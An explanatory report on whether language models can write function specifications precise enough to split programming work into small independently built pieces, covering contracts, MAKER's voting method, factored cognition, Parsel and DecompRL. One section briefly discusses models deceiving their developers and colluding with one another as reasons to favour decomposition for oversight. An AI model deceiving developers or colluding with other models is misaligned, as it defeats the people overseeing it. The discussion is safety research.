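# Can language models write function specifications good enough to split software work into small pieces?

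## What is a function specification, and why does splitting a task depend on it?

A function specification is a statement of what one small part of a program must do. The builder of that part learns from it which inputs to expect and which results to produce, and everyone else learns what they can rely on. Programmers have written specifications for one another for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind coding tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, now write both specifications and code. This raises the question of whether a model could split a large programming job into very small pieces and give each to a separate copy of itself, which would build its piece without looking at the rest.

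Fine-grained decomposition means splitting a job in this way, down to pieces about the size of one function. The decomposer, a model or a person, divides the job and writes a specification for each piece. An implementer builds one piece from its specification. The last step is integration, in which somebody joins the finished pieces and checks that the whole works. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a database engine, in which a parser reads the user's query, an optimizer plans the work and a third component carries it out. Developers can build these components in parallel because each has a clear specification, so the parser's output matches the input that the optimizer's builders planned for.

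### Functions and their contracts

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. For example, a function might convert Fahrenheit to Celsius or look up a customer's address. Code that uses a function "calls" it, and that code is the function's caller, or client.

A function's specification begins with its signature, which gives the function's name, its inputs and their types, and the type of its result. (A type is a kind of data, such as a whole number or a piece of text.) The rest of the specification is the function's contract, which consists of a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result must satisfy. MIT's *Specifications* (2023), a reading for a course on software construction, explains that if the precondition holds when the function is called, the postcondition must hold when it finishes. If the precondition fails, the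 function may do anything, including never finishing.

A small search problem shows how much can go wrong in so short a text. It comes from Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, who use it to introduce a benchmark of specification writing. The function receives a sorted list of whole numbers and a number k, and must return the leftmost position at which k occurs, or -1 if k does not occur. Positions count from zero. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 the right result for k = 20 is 1, and for k = 24 it is -1. Written out, the contract looks like this:

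```
signature      leftmost(a: list of integers, k: integer) -> integer
precondition   a[i] <= a[j] whenever i < j
postcondition  either the result is -1 and k occurs nowhere in a,
               or the result is a position r with a[r] = k,
               and no position before r holds k
```

The signature alone would fit many other functions, such as one that counts how often k occurs. The precondition that the list is sorted lets the implementer use binary search, which checks the middle number, discards the half that cannot contain k, and repeats. This takes about 18 checks in a list of 200,000 numbers, the longest that the original problem allows. If the list were unsorted, the function might have to check all 200,000.

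### Forms of specification

Programmers often write the contract as a prose comment of a line or two. A typical one, "Returns the position of k in the list", leaves open which of the three 20s counts and what happens with 24. A University of Washington lecture (2017) analyzes a similar comment, on a function that checks whether one list appears as a "sub-sequence" of another. The comment leaves unclear what the function should return for two empty lists and whether the matching items have to be next to each other. Sometimes a phrase that seems clear has two readings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects 1, 3, 4. A human developer can ask which is meant, but a language model typically writes code for the first reading,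 whichever one the user had in mind.

Examples and tests remove this kind of doubt one case at a time. A test can require that a search for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] return 1, but a function that always returns 1 would pass it. A test can also be stricter than the contract. In MIT's reading, the postcondition of a search function permits any matching position, so a test that searches for 7 in [7, 7, 7] and requires position 0 could fail correct code.

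An executable check is a short program that accepts or rejects an input or a result. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the task of finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The precondition checks, among other things, that exactly one such pair exists. The postcondition checks that the result consists of two different valid positions and that the numbers there add up to the target. Unlike any set of examples, this check covers every input in principle. In practice, it tests only the runs that take place, so a fault stays hidden if nobody tries an input that triggers it.

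Formal logic closes that gap. "No position before r holds k" becomes a formula about all positions, and a program called a verifier can try to prove that the code satisfies the formula for every permitted input. Verus is a verifier for the language Rust, and the language Dafny has one built in. Lahiri adds another form of specification, written in specialised languages for narrow jobs such as reading network messages. These specifications are so complete that a tool can generate correct code from them.

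Even a formula may not express what its author meant. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote for a function that collects the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements. More formal notation lets a machine check more, but the machine can only check the code against the formula, not against what the author intended.

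### A specification as a relation

Whatever its form, a specification divides pairs of inputs and results into permitted and forbidden ones. Mathematicians call the set of permitted pairs a relation, here R. For the search function, R pairs the input "10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20" with the result 1 but not with the result 3. An unsorted list appears in no pair, because the precondition excludes it. The inputs that appear in R form its domain, and a program p is correct when, for every input x in that domain, the pair (x, p(x)) belongs to R. An input may have several permitted results. For example, a route planner may return either of two equally fast driving routes.

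There are really two relations in play, the one the author intended and the one the author wrote. A specification is faithful, in the definition of Agarwal and colleagues, when

R(written) = R(intended).

A specification is too weak if it accepts an input or a result it should reject, and too strong if it rejects one it should accept. The same specification can be too weak in one place and too strong in another.

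Nobody can test the equation directly, because the intended relation usually exists only in somebody's head. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. Researchers therefore test specifications on sample cases. Agarwal and colleagues count a specification as faithful only if it accepts all the valid inputs and correct results they try and rejects all the invalid inputs and incorrect results. Passing is evidence that the specification is faithful, but the strength of that evidence depends on which cases were chosen.

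### Four faulty versions

Agarwal and colleagues give four ways to get the search function wrong, each of which a different kind of sample exposes.

Suppose the precondition requires a strictly increasing list, in which each number is larger than the one before. This specification is too strong because it excludes lists with repeats, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so callers with such lists have no guarantee of a correct result. Worse, the implementer may write code that satisfies the specification but is wrong for the intended job. In a strictly increasing list, k occurs at most once, so a binary search can stop at the first match it finds. Searching the list above for 20, it would look in the middle and return 2, but the leftmost 20 is at index 1.

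An author might instead forget to mention sorting, so that the precondition accepts the list 3, 2, 3. This specification is too weak. Binary search can miss k in an unsorted list, so a verifier would reject a binary search that does exactly what the author wanted. The implementer would have to use the slow scan from the left.

The specification is too strong if the postcondition forbids -1 and requires a position that holds k. No position holds 24, so no program can satisfy the contract when k = 24. An implementer with a verifier will get stuck attempting an impossible proof. An implementer without one has to invent a behavior, perhaps stopping with an error message, even though the caller expects -1.

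The postcondition that accepts any matching position is too weak, and probably the worst of the four, because nothing visibly fails. For k = 20 it permits the result 3, so code that returns 3 passes verification. But a caller that uses the leftmost position to count the numbers smaller than k would then get 3 when the true count is 1. The same postcondition would be correct for a function that is meant to return any match. OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear*, a bug report on Java's standard library, quotes documentation that expressly gives no guarantee about which of several equal elements the search will find.

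Agarwal and colleagues note that a specification that is too weak may let a verifier certify an incorrect program, while one that is too strong may cause a correct program to fail. This is true of postconditions, but the effects are reversed for preconditions. The overly strong requirement that lists be strictly increasing let a wrong program through, and the missing requirement that lists be sorted blocked a correct one. It therefore helps to distinguish preconditions from postconditions when reading a figure for how many specifications were "too weak".

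### A clash of vocabulary

The literature mostly calls these properties "sound" and "complete", but papers use the words in opposite senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak, meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it is not too strong, meaning that it does not reject valid implementations. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the words as Lahiri does but compares the specification with an existing program instead of with an intention, so a specification that exactly matches a buggy program counts as both sound and complete. Chen and colleagues use "correct" instead of "sound".

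| | Term for "not too weak" | Term for "not too strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Lahiri | complete | sound |
| Huang and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Chen and colleagues | complete | correct |

This report uses "too weak" and "too strong" for all of these. The terms carry a small risk of confusion because textbooks such as MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026) use them differently. There, a "stronger" specification is one that fewer implementations satisfy, and one way to make it stronger is to weaken its precondition, since the code must then handle more inputs. By that definition, the version that demands strictly increasing lists is weaker than the intended one. This report calls it too strong because it rejects inputs that it should accept.

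### Working from the specification alone

A function's implementer and its caller can work separately only if both rely on the specification alone, without looking at each other's code.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist David Parnas, whose paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) treated a module as an assignment of responsibility. Parnas held that dividing a program into modules includes making all the design decisions needed before people can work independently. He compared two designs for a program that produces an index. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules share tables in memory, so every builder needs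 to know, for example, that each machine word holds four characters and that a special character marks the end of a word in the text. The builders have to agree on the table formats together, and later changing how the program stores lines would force changes in every module.

Parnas's alternative confines each such decision to a single module and hides it from the rest. Only the line-storage module contains the details of how lines are stored in memory. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. The builders then need to agree on little more than the names of functions and the number and types of their inputs, so Parnas expected independent work to begin much earlier. This gain comes from where the designer divides the program, and a decomposer that divides it along the steps of a flowchart will need much longer specifications.

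Earlier the same year, Parnas had written in *A technique for software module specification with examples* that a specification should give other people enough information to write software that works with the piece, and no more than that. Parnas admitted to breaking the second part of this rule in the index program, and called it a design error. The specification of the rotating module prescribed the order of the rotations, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a design that produces the rotations alphabetically and leaves the sorting module with nothing to do.

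Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, described the rule in the language of contracts. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. A client who meets these conditions is entitled to delivery, and the courier cannot add others. The contract also protects the courier from having to do more than it states.

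In software, a contract lets programmers assign blame for a bug. The caller is at fault if a call violates the precondition, and the function is at fault if its result violates the postcondition. Meyer also wanted exactly one side to be responsible for each condition, and advised against the common habit of checking everything on both sides just in case. A stronger precondition makes the function easier to implement but harder to call. If the caller and the function both satisfy the contract and the combined program still misbehaves, the fault is in the contract itself, and reworking either piece to fit it more closely will not help.

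A contract can also be too weak for a caller even when the function's code is correct. Huang and colleagues point out that verifiers check a caller using only the specification of the function it calls. They give the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that requires only a result no smaller than any number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, that postcondition would permit 100. Even if the code always returns 5, nobody can prove from the contract that the result is in the list, so a caller that depends on this fact will not verify. A person or model writing the caller without seeing the code also has only the contract to rely on.

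### Wrong specifications and silent ones

Each of the four faulty versions of the search function permits or forbids something against the author's intention. A specification can also cause problems by leaving a choice open.

Most choices a specification leaves open are harmless, and many are useful. MIT's course material calls a specification underdetermined when it allows several results for the same input and lets the implementer choose. If a caller wants any position that holds k, letting the function return the first one it finds makes the code faster without harming the caller. Problems arise when two pieces have to make the same choice. Suppose the specification for the search function asks for "some number that is not a valid position" when k is absent. One implementer returns -1. Another returns the length of the list, as one of MIT's sample functions does. Both results meet the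 specification, but a caller written to expect -1 will treat the 5 returned for a five-number list as a valid position and try to read a sixth number that does not exist.

Comparing R(written) with R(intended) may not reveal this. If the author had no preference between -1 and the length, both relations contain both results, and the specification is faithful. But nothing ensures that the caller handles whichever result the function returns, and examining the function alone will not reveal that gap.

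Some of these agreements are so habitual that people forget they are making them. MIT's 2026 reading gives the example of a function that adds up the absolute values of a list. Its builder saves memory by overwriting the caller's list with the absolute values before adding them. For -5, -3, -2 the function correctly returns 10. But when the caller next asks for the ordinary sum of the same list, the result is 10 instead of -10, because the minus signs are gone. One can blame the builder, since by convention a function doesn't change its inputs unless its specification allows it. Such background rules work as long as both parties know them. Meyer allowed for them too, likening them to the laws and business customs that apply to every contract without being written into it.

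Parnas called decisions that affect more than one module "system level" and insisted that work on the modules could not start until those decisions were made. The decomposer can fix the case of the absent k by adding one clause, "return -1 if k does not occur", before anyone starts building. Noticing that the clause is needed is harder, because it requires knowing about the caller as well as the function.

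## What could be gained from very small pieces if every specification were right?

If the decomposer noticed every such clause, no implementer would have to guess, and very small pieces would have several advantages over one large job. Each piece would take little skill or memory to build, so a cheap model could do it. Implementers could work in parallel. A mistake would affect only one piece, which could be redone without changing the others. People would also find a short function easier to check than a long program.

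### A million moves without an error

The best evidence that cheap models and local corrections can complete a very long task comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D - 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

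According to Meyerson and colleagues, when the leading language models of 2025 had to write out a whole Towers of Hanoi solution in one go, they usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that, because one wrong move ruins the answer.

MAKER used separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

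### Voting until one answer leads by k

On its own, gpt-4.1-mini was not nearly accurate enough for this. In trials on a sample of moves, it got 0.22% wrong. At that rate, it would make about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle.

MAKER therefore queried a model for the same move several times and counted identical answers as votes. It accepted the first answer to lead every other by k votes. With k = 3, a move is settled if the first three answers match. If one of them differs, the vote is 2 to 1, and the system continues querying until some answer leads by three, for example at 4 to 1.

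To work out how well this does, Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right answer, which comes up with probability p, competes with a single wrong answer, which comes up with probability 1 - p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins 4 to 1. Its probability is p^4 (1-p). Now swap every vote, so that the wrong answer wins 4 to 1. The probability becomes p (1-p)^4. The first sequence is (p/(1-p))^3 times as likely as the second, and the same ratio holds for every such pair, whether the final count is 3 to 0 or 10 to 7. The odds of a right decision are therefore (p/(1-p))^k to 1, which gives

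```
P(one step right)     =  1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

P(all s steps right)  =  (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)^(-s)
```

With an error rate of 0.0022, the ratio (1-p)/p is also about 0.0022, and each extra vote of lead multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by that ratio. A lead of two votes leaves about five wrong decisions in a million, which would give MAKER only a 0.6% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three leaves about one in 93 million, which raises the chance of finishing to almost 99%.

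Solving the second formula for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target probability t of getting everything right:

```
k_min  =  ln(t^(-1/s) - 1) / ln((1-p)/p),  rounded up
```

For t = 0.95 and s = 1,048,575, the numerator is -16.83, and the denominator for gpt-4.1-mini is -6.12. The quotient is 2.75, which rounds up to k = 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used.

These gains depend on errors varying from one call to the next. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the wrong decision more certain. A wrong specification can cause this, because implementers who follow it carefully will agree on the wrong result. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, so its errors seemed to be mostly independent.

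In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and many of these cases involved rambling or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter answers. MAKER discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

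One move still took eighteen votes. Meyerson and colleagues say that a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, but both wrong answers they print for this one contain the same mistake. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top, and the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The prompt showed the list's order only through an example with three disks. Stating that the last number is the top disk might have prevented the mistake.

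### What the pieces cost

When errors are rare, each move needs about k calls, so the whole job needs about s × k calls, or a little over three million for the twenty-disk puzzle. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. A thirty-disk puzzle has over a billion moves, about a thousand times as many, but by the formula a lead of four votes would be enough.

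Meyerson and colleagues used these formulas to choose a model before paying for the full run. They measured error rates on sample moves and used October 2025 prices to estimate what each model would cost for a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Moves wrong | Lead needed (k) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
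| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

The most accurate model, o3-mini, would have cost nearly three times as much as gpt-4.1-mini. The small open model gpt-oss-20B made sixteen times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini but would still have cost half as much. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable. A low price per token doesn't help if the model can barely do the step. Tokens from gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much as those from gpt-4.1-mini, but it would have needed so many extra votes that it would have been twelve times as expensive overall. Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, got every sampled move wrong, so more votes would not have helped.

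The formulas also cover larger pieces. If each call makes m moves, a vote helps only when all m are right, and the cost becomes roughly

```
cost  =  c × s × k / (p^(m-1) × (2p-1))
```

where c is the price of generating one move. The term p^(m-1) makes the cost grow exponentially with m, and Meyerson and colleagues take this as the main argument for the smallest possible pieces. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, though, the growth starts slowly. The term multiplies the cost by about 1.2 for 100 moves per call, by 9 for 1,000, and by nearly four billion for 10,000. Pieces of 100 moves would also need a lead of only two votes, so the formula makes them slightly cheaper than single moves.

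A piece therefore has to be much shorter than the distance between errors, here about 455 moves, but it doesn't have to be as short as possible. A more accurate model can take larger pieces. The calculation assumes that a model is as accurate at the end of a long answer as at the beginning, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that models become less reliable as their own earlier output grows.

MAKER is weaker evidence that small pieces save time. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the moves must run in sequence because each call starts from the position the last one produced. Software can allow more parallel work, since the builders of a parser and an optimizer can start on the same day once the contracts for both are fixed.

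### One specification, used a million times

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The previous move and the current position therefore determined the one right answer.

Each call in effect had a postcondition that permitted only one result. The researchers wrote the prompt once, and a program filled in the position more than a million times. Software with a thousand functions needs roughly a thousand different contracts, and somebody has to think of each one. MAKER measured how reliably a model follows a good specification, not whether it can find the subtasks or specify them.

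Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They separate "insights", meaning ideas and plans, from execution, and write that they chose the set-up to isolate execution. They take the definition of a step as given and call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. They also ask whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find. They note that the strategy in the prompt is the one models most often suggest by themselves. This is some evidence that models can find a decomposition, but the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution, which a new program doesn't have.

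A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they used it to test long, exact execution because the right answer to every step is known. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), which appeared a month later, uses the same puzzle for much the same purpose, but accepts any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

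### When the model does the splitting

An appendix to the MAKER paper describes a small experiment that comes closer to what software would need. The task was to multiply two large numbers, and gpt-4.1-mini had to split the work into pieces itself.

A decomposer call received the problem and proposed two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers. For 47,312 × 58,206, for example, it might propose computing 47,312 × 58,000 and 47,312 × 206 and adding the results. The system collected 2k - 1 such proposals, and other calls voted for the best one. It then split each smaller problem the same way until no further split was possible or it had gone five levels deep. Finally, it solved the smallest problems and combined the answers level by level, with a vote each time. Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers.

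So a model can write subtasks that separate copies of it solve correctly, at least in arithmetic. Arithmetic makes this easy because a problem like "47,312 × 206" is already a complete specification, with one right answer and no room for two builders to make different assumptions. Meyerson and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect open-ended tasks to be harder, partly because two good plans rarely match word for word, so the system cannot simply count identical answers.

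*Factored cognition*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes similar experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The researchers got GPT-3 to solve toy arithmetic tasks that it otherwise could not by breaking them into smaller steps. They too regarded the evidence as preliminary.

### Factored cognition and relay programming

Ought, a non-profit research lab, was testing a similar idea with people in 2018, under the name factored cognition. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes it as solving complex thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained sub-tasks, which somebody can solve without knowing the wider context. For instance, a person might do one part of a hard physics problem without knowing that it involves physics. Ought hoped that such methods would let AI systems take on hard tasks in a way that people could supervise.

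One series of trials used programming problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and code. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports that 98 players spent about 47 hours over 281 turns on 40 problems and solved four of them.

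That result is less bad than it looks, because each problem got only about seven turns, or 70 minutes in total, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans thought that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they had not compared the two rigorously, and most players had little practice at working this way. Ought adds that some of the players could not have solved the problems alone either.

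On one problem, a chain of 41 players made good progress but never got the right answer, because one faulty line of code survived to the end. Nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One player recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and spending the whole turn reading. The same player did best when an earlier player had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which requires no knowledge of the larger problem. The earlier player had, in effect, written a good function specification. Ought also found it helpful when players wrote tests for the parts and spent some of their turn preparing the next one.

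People in the relay had limited time, but nothing was hidden from them. A second series, using software called Mosaic, came closer to fine-grained decomposition. Participants divided a question into a tree of smaller ones, and each worked on one small part at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, a US college entrance test. Ought reports that questions which take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so most were unfinished when the one-hour sessions ended. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

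This overhead would be different for language models. A person may need ten minutes to read ten pages, while a model needs seconds, and nobody has to recruit a model or keep its attention. But people and models both have to write out what the next worker must know, and both may leave out something important.

### Does hiding the context help?

In 2023, people began to dispute openly whether language models gain anything from working this way. Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that it is safer to build capable systems by joining models along lines that people understand than by training one large model to do everything. Dividing a complicated task into simple parts makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why, and gives people more places to step in. It also lets weaker models reach a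 given level of performance, and Christiano considered weaker models less likely to deceive their developers.

Some evidence supports the claim about inspection. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a paper from Anthropic, examines a method in which a model divides a question into subquestions and answers each in a new context, without seeing the rest. This made the written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it was a better guide to how the model reached its answer. Meyerson and colleagues add that a model which sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit, and has less opportunity to collude with others. None of this helps with faults between the pieces. For example, an inspector could approve both the search function that returns the length of the list and the caller that expects -1.

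Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the method worked at all. In a comment on the post (2023), Habryka distinguished prompts that lead a model to reason step by step from factored cognition, in which a separate process solves a sub-problem and reports back. Habryka knew of no task, except contrived ones, where factored cognition did better than a good prompt, and expected developers to rely on training models end to end on whole tasks. Another commenter offered the example of Voyager, an agent built from several language-model components that plays Minecraft. Habryka accepted it as a good example but suspected that a well-funded lab would get further by training. Christiano agreed that complex arrangements of models had added little so far, and gave a 50% chance that hiding context would improve performance about as much as step-by-step reasoning had.

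Habryka's forecast about training has held up well. Since 2024, the leading developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to work through long problems in a single run. Christiano had also predicted that step-by-step reasoning and tool use would increasingly outperform quick answers, and a later commenter in the same thread cited studies that support this. Those studies don't involve hidden context, so they don't settle the 50% prediction.

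MAKER is the most impressive case so far in which each call saw almost nothing of the whole task, but hiding the context was only part of the method. Without voting, gpt-4.1-mini would have made about 455 moves on average before going wrong. That is not much better than other models that attempted the puzzle in one run, which Meyerson and colleagues say went wrong after a few hundred steps. The split helped because single moves are short enough for independent answers to match exactly, so errors could be found by counting matching answers. Two correct versions of the same function rarely match line by line, so a system that builds software has to compare what they do.

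## How do models split a program into functions and build each one separately?

Parsel, a system from 2022, and DecompRL, from July 2026, build whole programs by running different versions of functions and comparing the results. In both systems, a model first writes a plan that consists of function specifications. Separate model calls then write several versions of each function, and an ordinary program tests combinations of those versions.

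### Plans, versions and search in Parsel

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a small language for plans and a program that turns the plans into working code. A plan contains descriptions, constraints and references. A description gives a function's signature and a sentence or two about what the function does. A constraint is a test, usually an input with the expected result. A reference names another function that the described function should call.

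One of their plans decides which cities should get an airport. Roads connect pairs of cities, any two cities with airports are also connected, and the aim is to connect all the cities as cheaply as possible. Shortened, the plan looks like this:

```
select_airport_cities(road_costs, airport_costs):
    list the cities to give airports so that the total cost is lowest
    test: every road costs 3, every airport costs 10 -> no airports

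    sky_city_cost(road_costs, airport_costs):
        add the sky to the cost table as an extra city
    minimum_spanning_tree(costs):
        find the cheapest set of links that joins everything up
    final_node_connectors(links):
        list the cities linked to the last one, or none if there is only one
```

The plan treats an airport as a road to the sky. The final clause, "or none if there is only one", makes sense only to somebody who knows the whole problem, because a single airport has no other airport to fly to. If the description had asked only for the cities linked to the last one, an implementer would have had no reason to add the exception.

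To build a function, Parsel gives a code-writing model the function's description and the descriptions of the functions it calls, but not their code. The model writes several versions of the function. Since no version depends on how another function is implemented, Parsel can combine any version of one function with any version of the others.

How much Parsel has to search depends on which functions have tests. If every function has its own tests, Parsel starts with the functions that call no others, keeps a version of each that passes, and then moves up to their callers. With four functions and eight versions of each, it has at most 32 versions to test. If only the top function has tests, Parsel can test the other three only as parts of a complete program, which leaves 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 programs to try. Functions that call each other in a circle also have to pass together.

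If no combination passes, Parsel has an optional setting that splits the task further. It asks the model which helper functions the failed function needs, adds their descriptions to the plan, collects versions of them and searches again. The helpers need no tests of their own, because Parsel checks them using the failed function's tests. If the code calls an undefined function, Parsel can also have the model write it, using the call as its specification.

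### What Parsel achieved

Zelikman and colleagues tested Parsel on the competition-level programming problems in the APPS collection. GPT-3 outlined the solutions, and Codex, an OpenAI model for code, turned the outlines into Parsel plans and wrote the functions. With eight plans per problem, 16 versions of each function and up to 100,000 combinations per plan, Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier method. When Codex wrote whole programs from the same kind of outline, with the same budget, it solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems, so the outlines alone do not explain the improvement.

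On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, GPT-4 wrote the plans, functions and tests for Parsel. The share solved rose from 67% to 85%, but most of that gain came from using the tests to choose among programs. GPT-4 reached 81% without Parsel when it wrote a similar number of whole programs and the same tests were used to choose among them.

Splitting also created at least one new failure. GPT-4 could convert decimal numbers to binary on its own but not with Parsel. The plans often relied on a function called `update_decimal` to change a whole number held by its caller, which a Python function cannot do.

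In a small trial, one of the researchers, an experienced contest programmer, wrote plans by hand for ten APPS problems and solved five of them in six hours. Plans written by GPT-3 had led to two solutions, with eight attempts at each problem. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that writing the plan was a key bottleneck. The comparison favours the human, who could see what went wrong and revise the plan. The programmer also found that adding tests often worked better than clarifying a description.

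### The independence assumption in DecompRL

Parsel used existing models without training them further. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write plans and functions for this kind of search. The researchers, most of them at Meta, use programming contest problems. Their decomposer writes a plan of up to six Python functions, each with a signature and a docstring (a comment that describes the function).

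When a model writes a program in one go, it can see the functions it has already written. Call the plan D and the code of the functions I_1, I_2 and so on. The probability of a particular program is then

```
P(D) × P(I_1 | D) × P(I_2 | D, I_1) × P(I_3 | D, I_1, I_2) × ...
```

where P(I_2 | D, I_1) means the probability of writing I_2 after seeing the plan and I_1. DecompRL replaces this with

```
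P(D) × P(I_1 | D) × P(I_2 | D) × P(I_3 | D) × ...
```

so that each function depends on the plan and on none of the other code. Statisticians call this conditional independence: once the plan is fixed, knowing how one function turned out tells you nothing about how another will.

The plan therefore has to specify anything that two functions must agree on. Suppose it leaves open whether a search function returns -1 or the list's length when it finds nothing, and implementers choose each option equally often. A model writing one long program can look back and see which it chose, but separate implementers of the search function and its caller will agree only half the time. If six functions all had to make the same choice, they would agree once in 32 attempts on average. For this reason, the decomposer's prompt instructs it to write docstrings that fully describe each function's behavior and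 to make any shared data an explicit input.

The separation is less strict than the formula shows, because every implementer also receives the full contest problem statement, which the formula omits for brevity. An implementer can fill many gaps in the plan by reading that statement. This would be harder if the task were a large software project.

### How a few dozen calls give thousands of programs

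DecompRL builds each function independently, so it can produce many programs from few model calls. A plan with n functions and k versions of each takes one call for the plan and nk for the versions, or nk + 1 in total. Choosing one version of each function gives k^n possible programs. With six functions and eight versions of each, 49 calls give 262,144 programs.

To see why this helps, suppose each function comes out right half the time, regardless of the others. A whole program of six functions is then right once in 64 attempts on average, so 49 attempts have a 54% chance of including a right one. Recombination works if at least one of the eight versions of each function is right, and the chance of that is (1 - 0.5^8)^6, or about 98%.

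The calculation assumes that each version of a function is right or wrong regardless of which versions of the other functions it is combined with. Decugis and colleagues checked this on 20 plans that had produced at least one passing program, with up to four versions of each function. They counted a version as good if it appeared in any passing program, and predicted that every combination of good versions would pass. This held for every combination in 17 of the 20 plans. Across all 20, 859 of the predicted combinations passed and 34 failed, even though each version in those 34 had worked in some other program.

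Mismatches were rare, but the sample was biased towards that result because the check included only plans that produced a passing program. It would have left out any plan so vague that no combination of its functions fitted together.

### Training the decomposer and the implementer in turn

DecompRL uses reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, a decomposer and an implementer. For each problem, the decomposer writes eight plans, the implementer writes eight versions of each function, and the system tests 512 randomly chosen combinations per plan. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of the problem's hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Decugis and colleagues first train the decomposer for 30,000 steps while the implementer stays fixed, then train the implementer for 30,000 steps while the decomposer stays fixed.

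Because the two copies are trained in turn, each learns to work with a partner that is not changing. When the researchers trained both at once, the models' outputs became less varied, which leaves little to recombine. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, skipping the implementer's training did no harm. They concluded that the decomposer was the main bottleneck, as Zelikman and colleagues had found with Parsel.

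Since one reward depends on a plan and several functions, the system has to divide the credit. It computes a score from all the results for a problem and then again without the results that involved a particular plan, and the difference is that plan's credit. To credit a function version, it compares results in the same way. The score for rewards r_1 to r_N is

```
score  =  β × ln( (e^(r_1/β) + ... + e^(r_N/β)) / N )
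```

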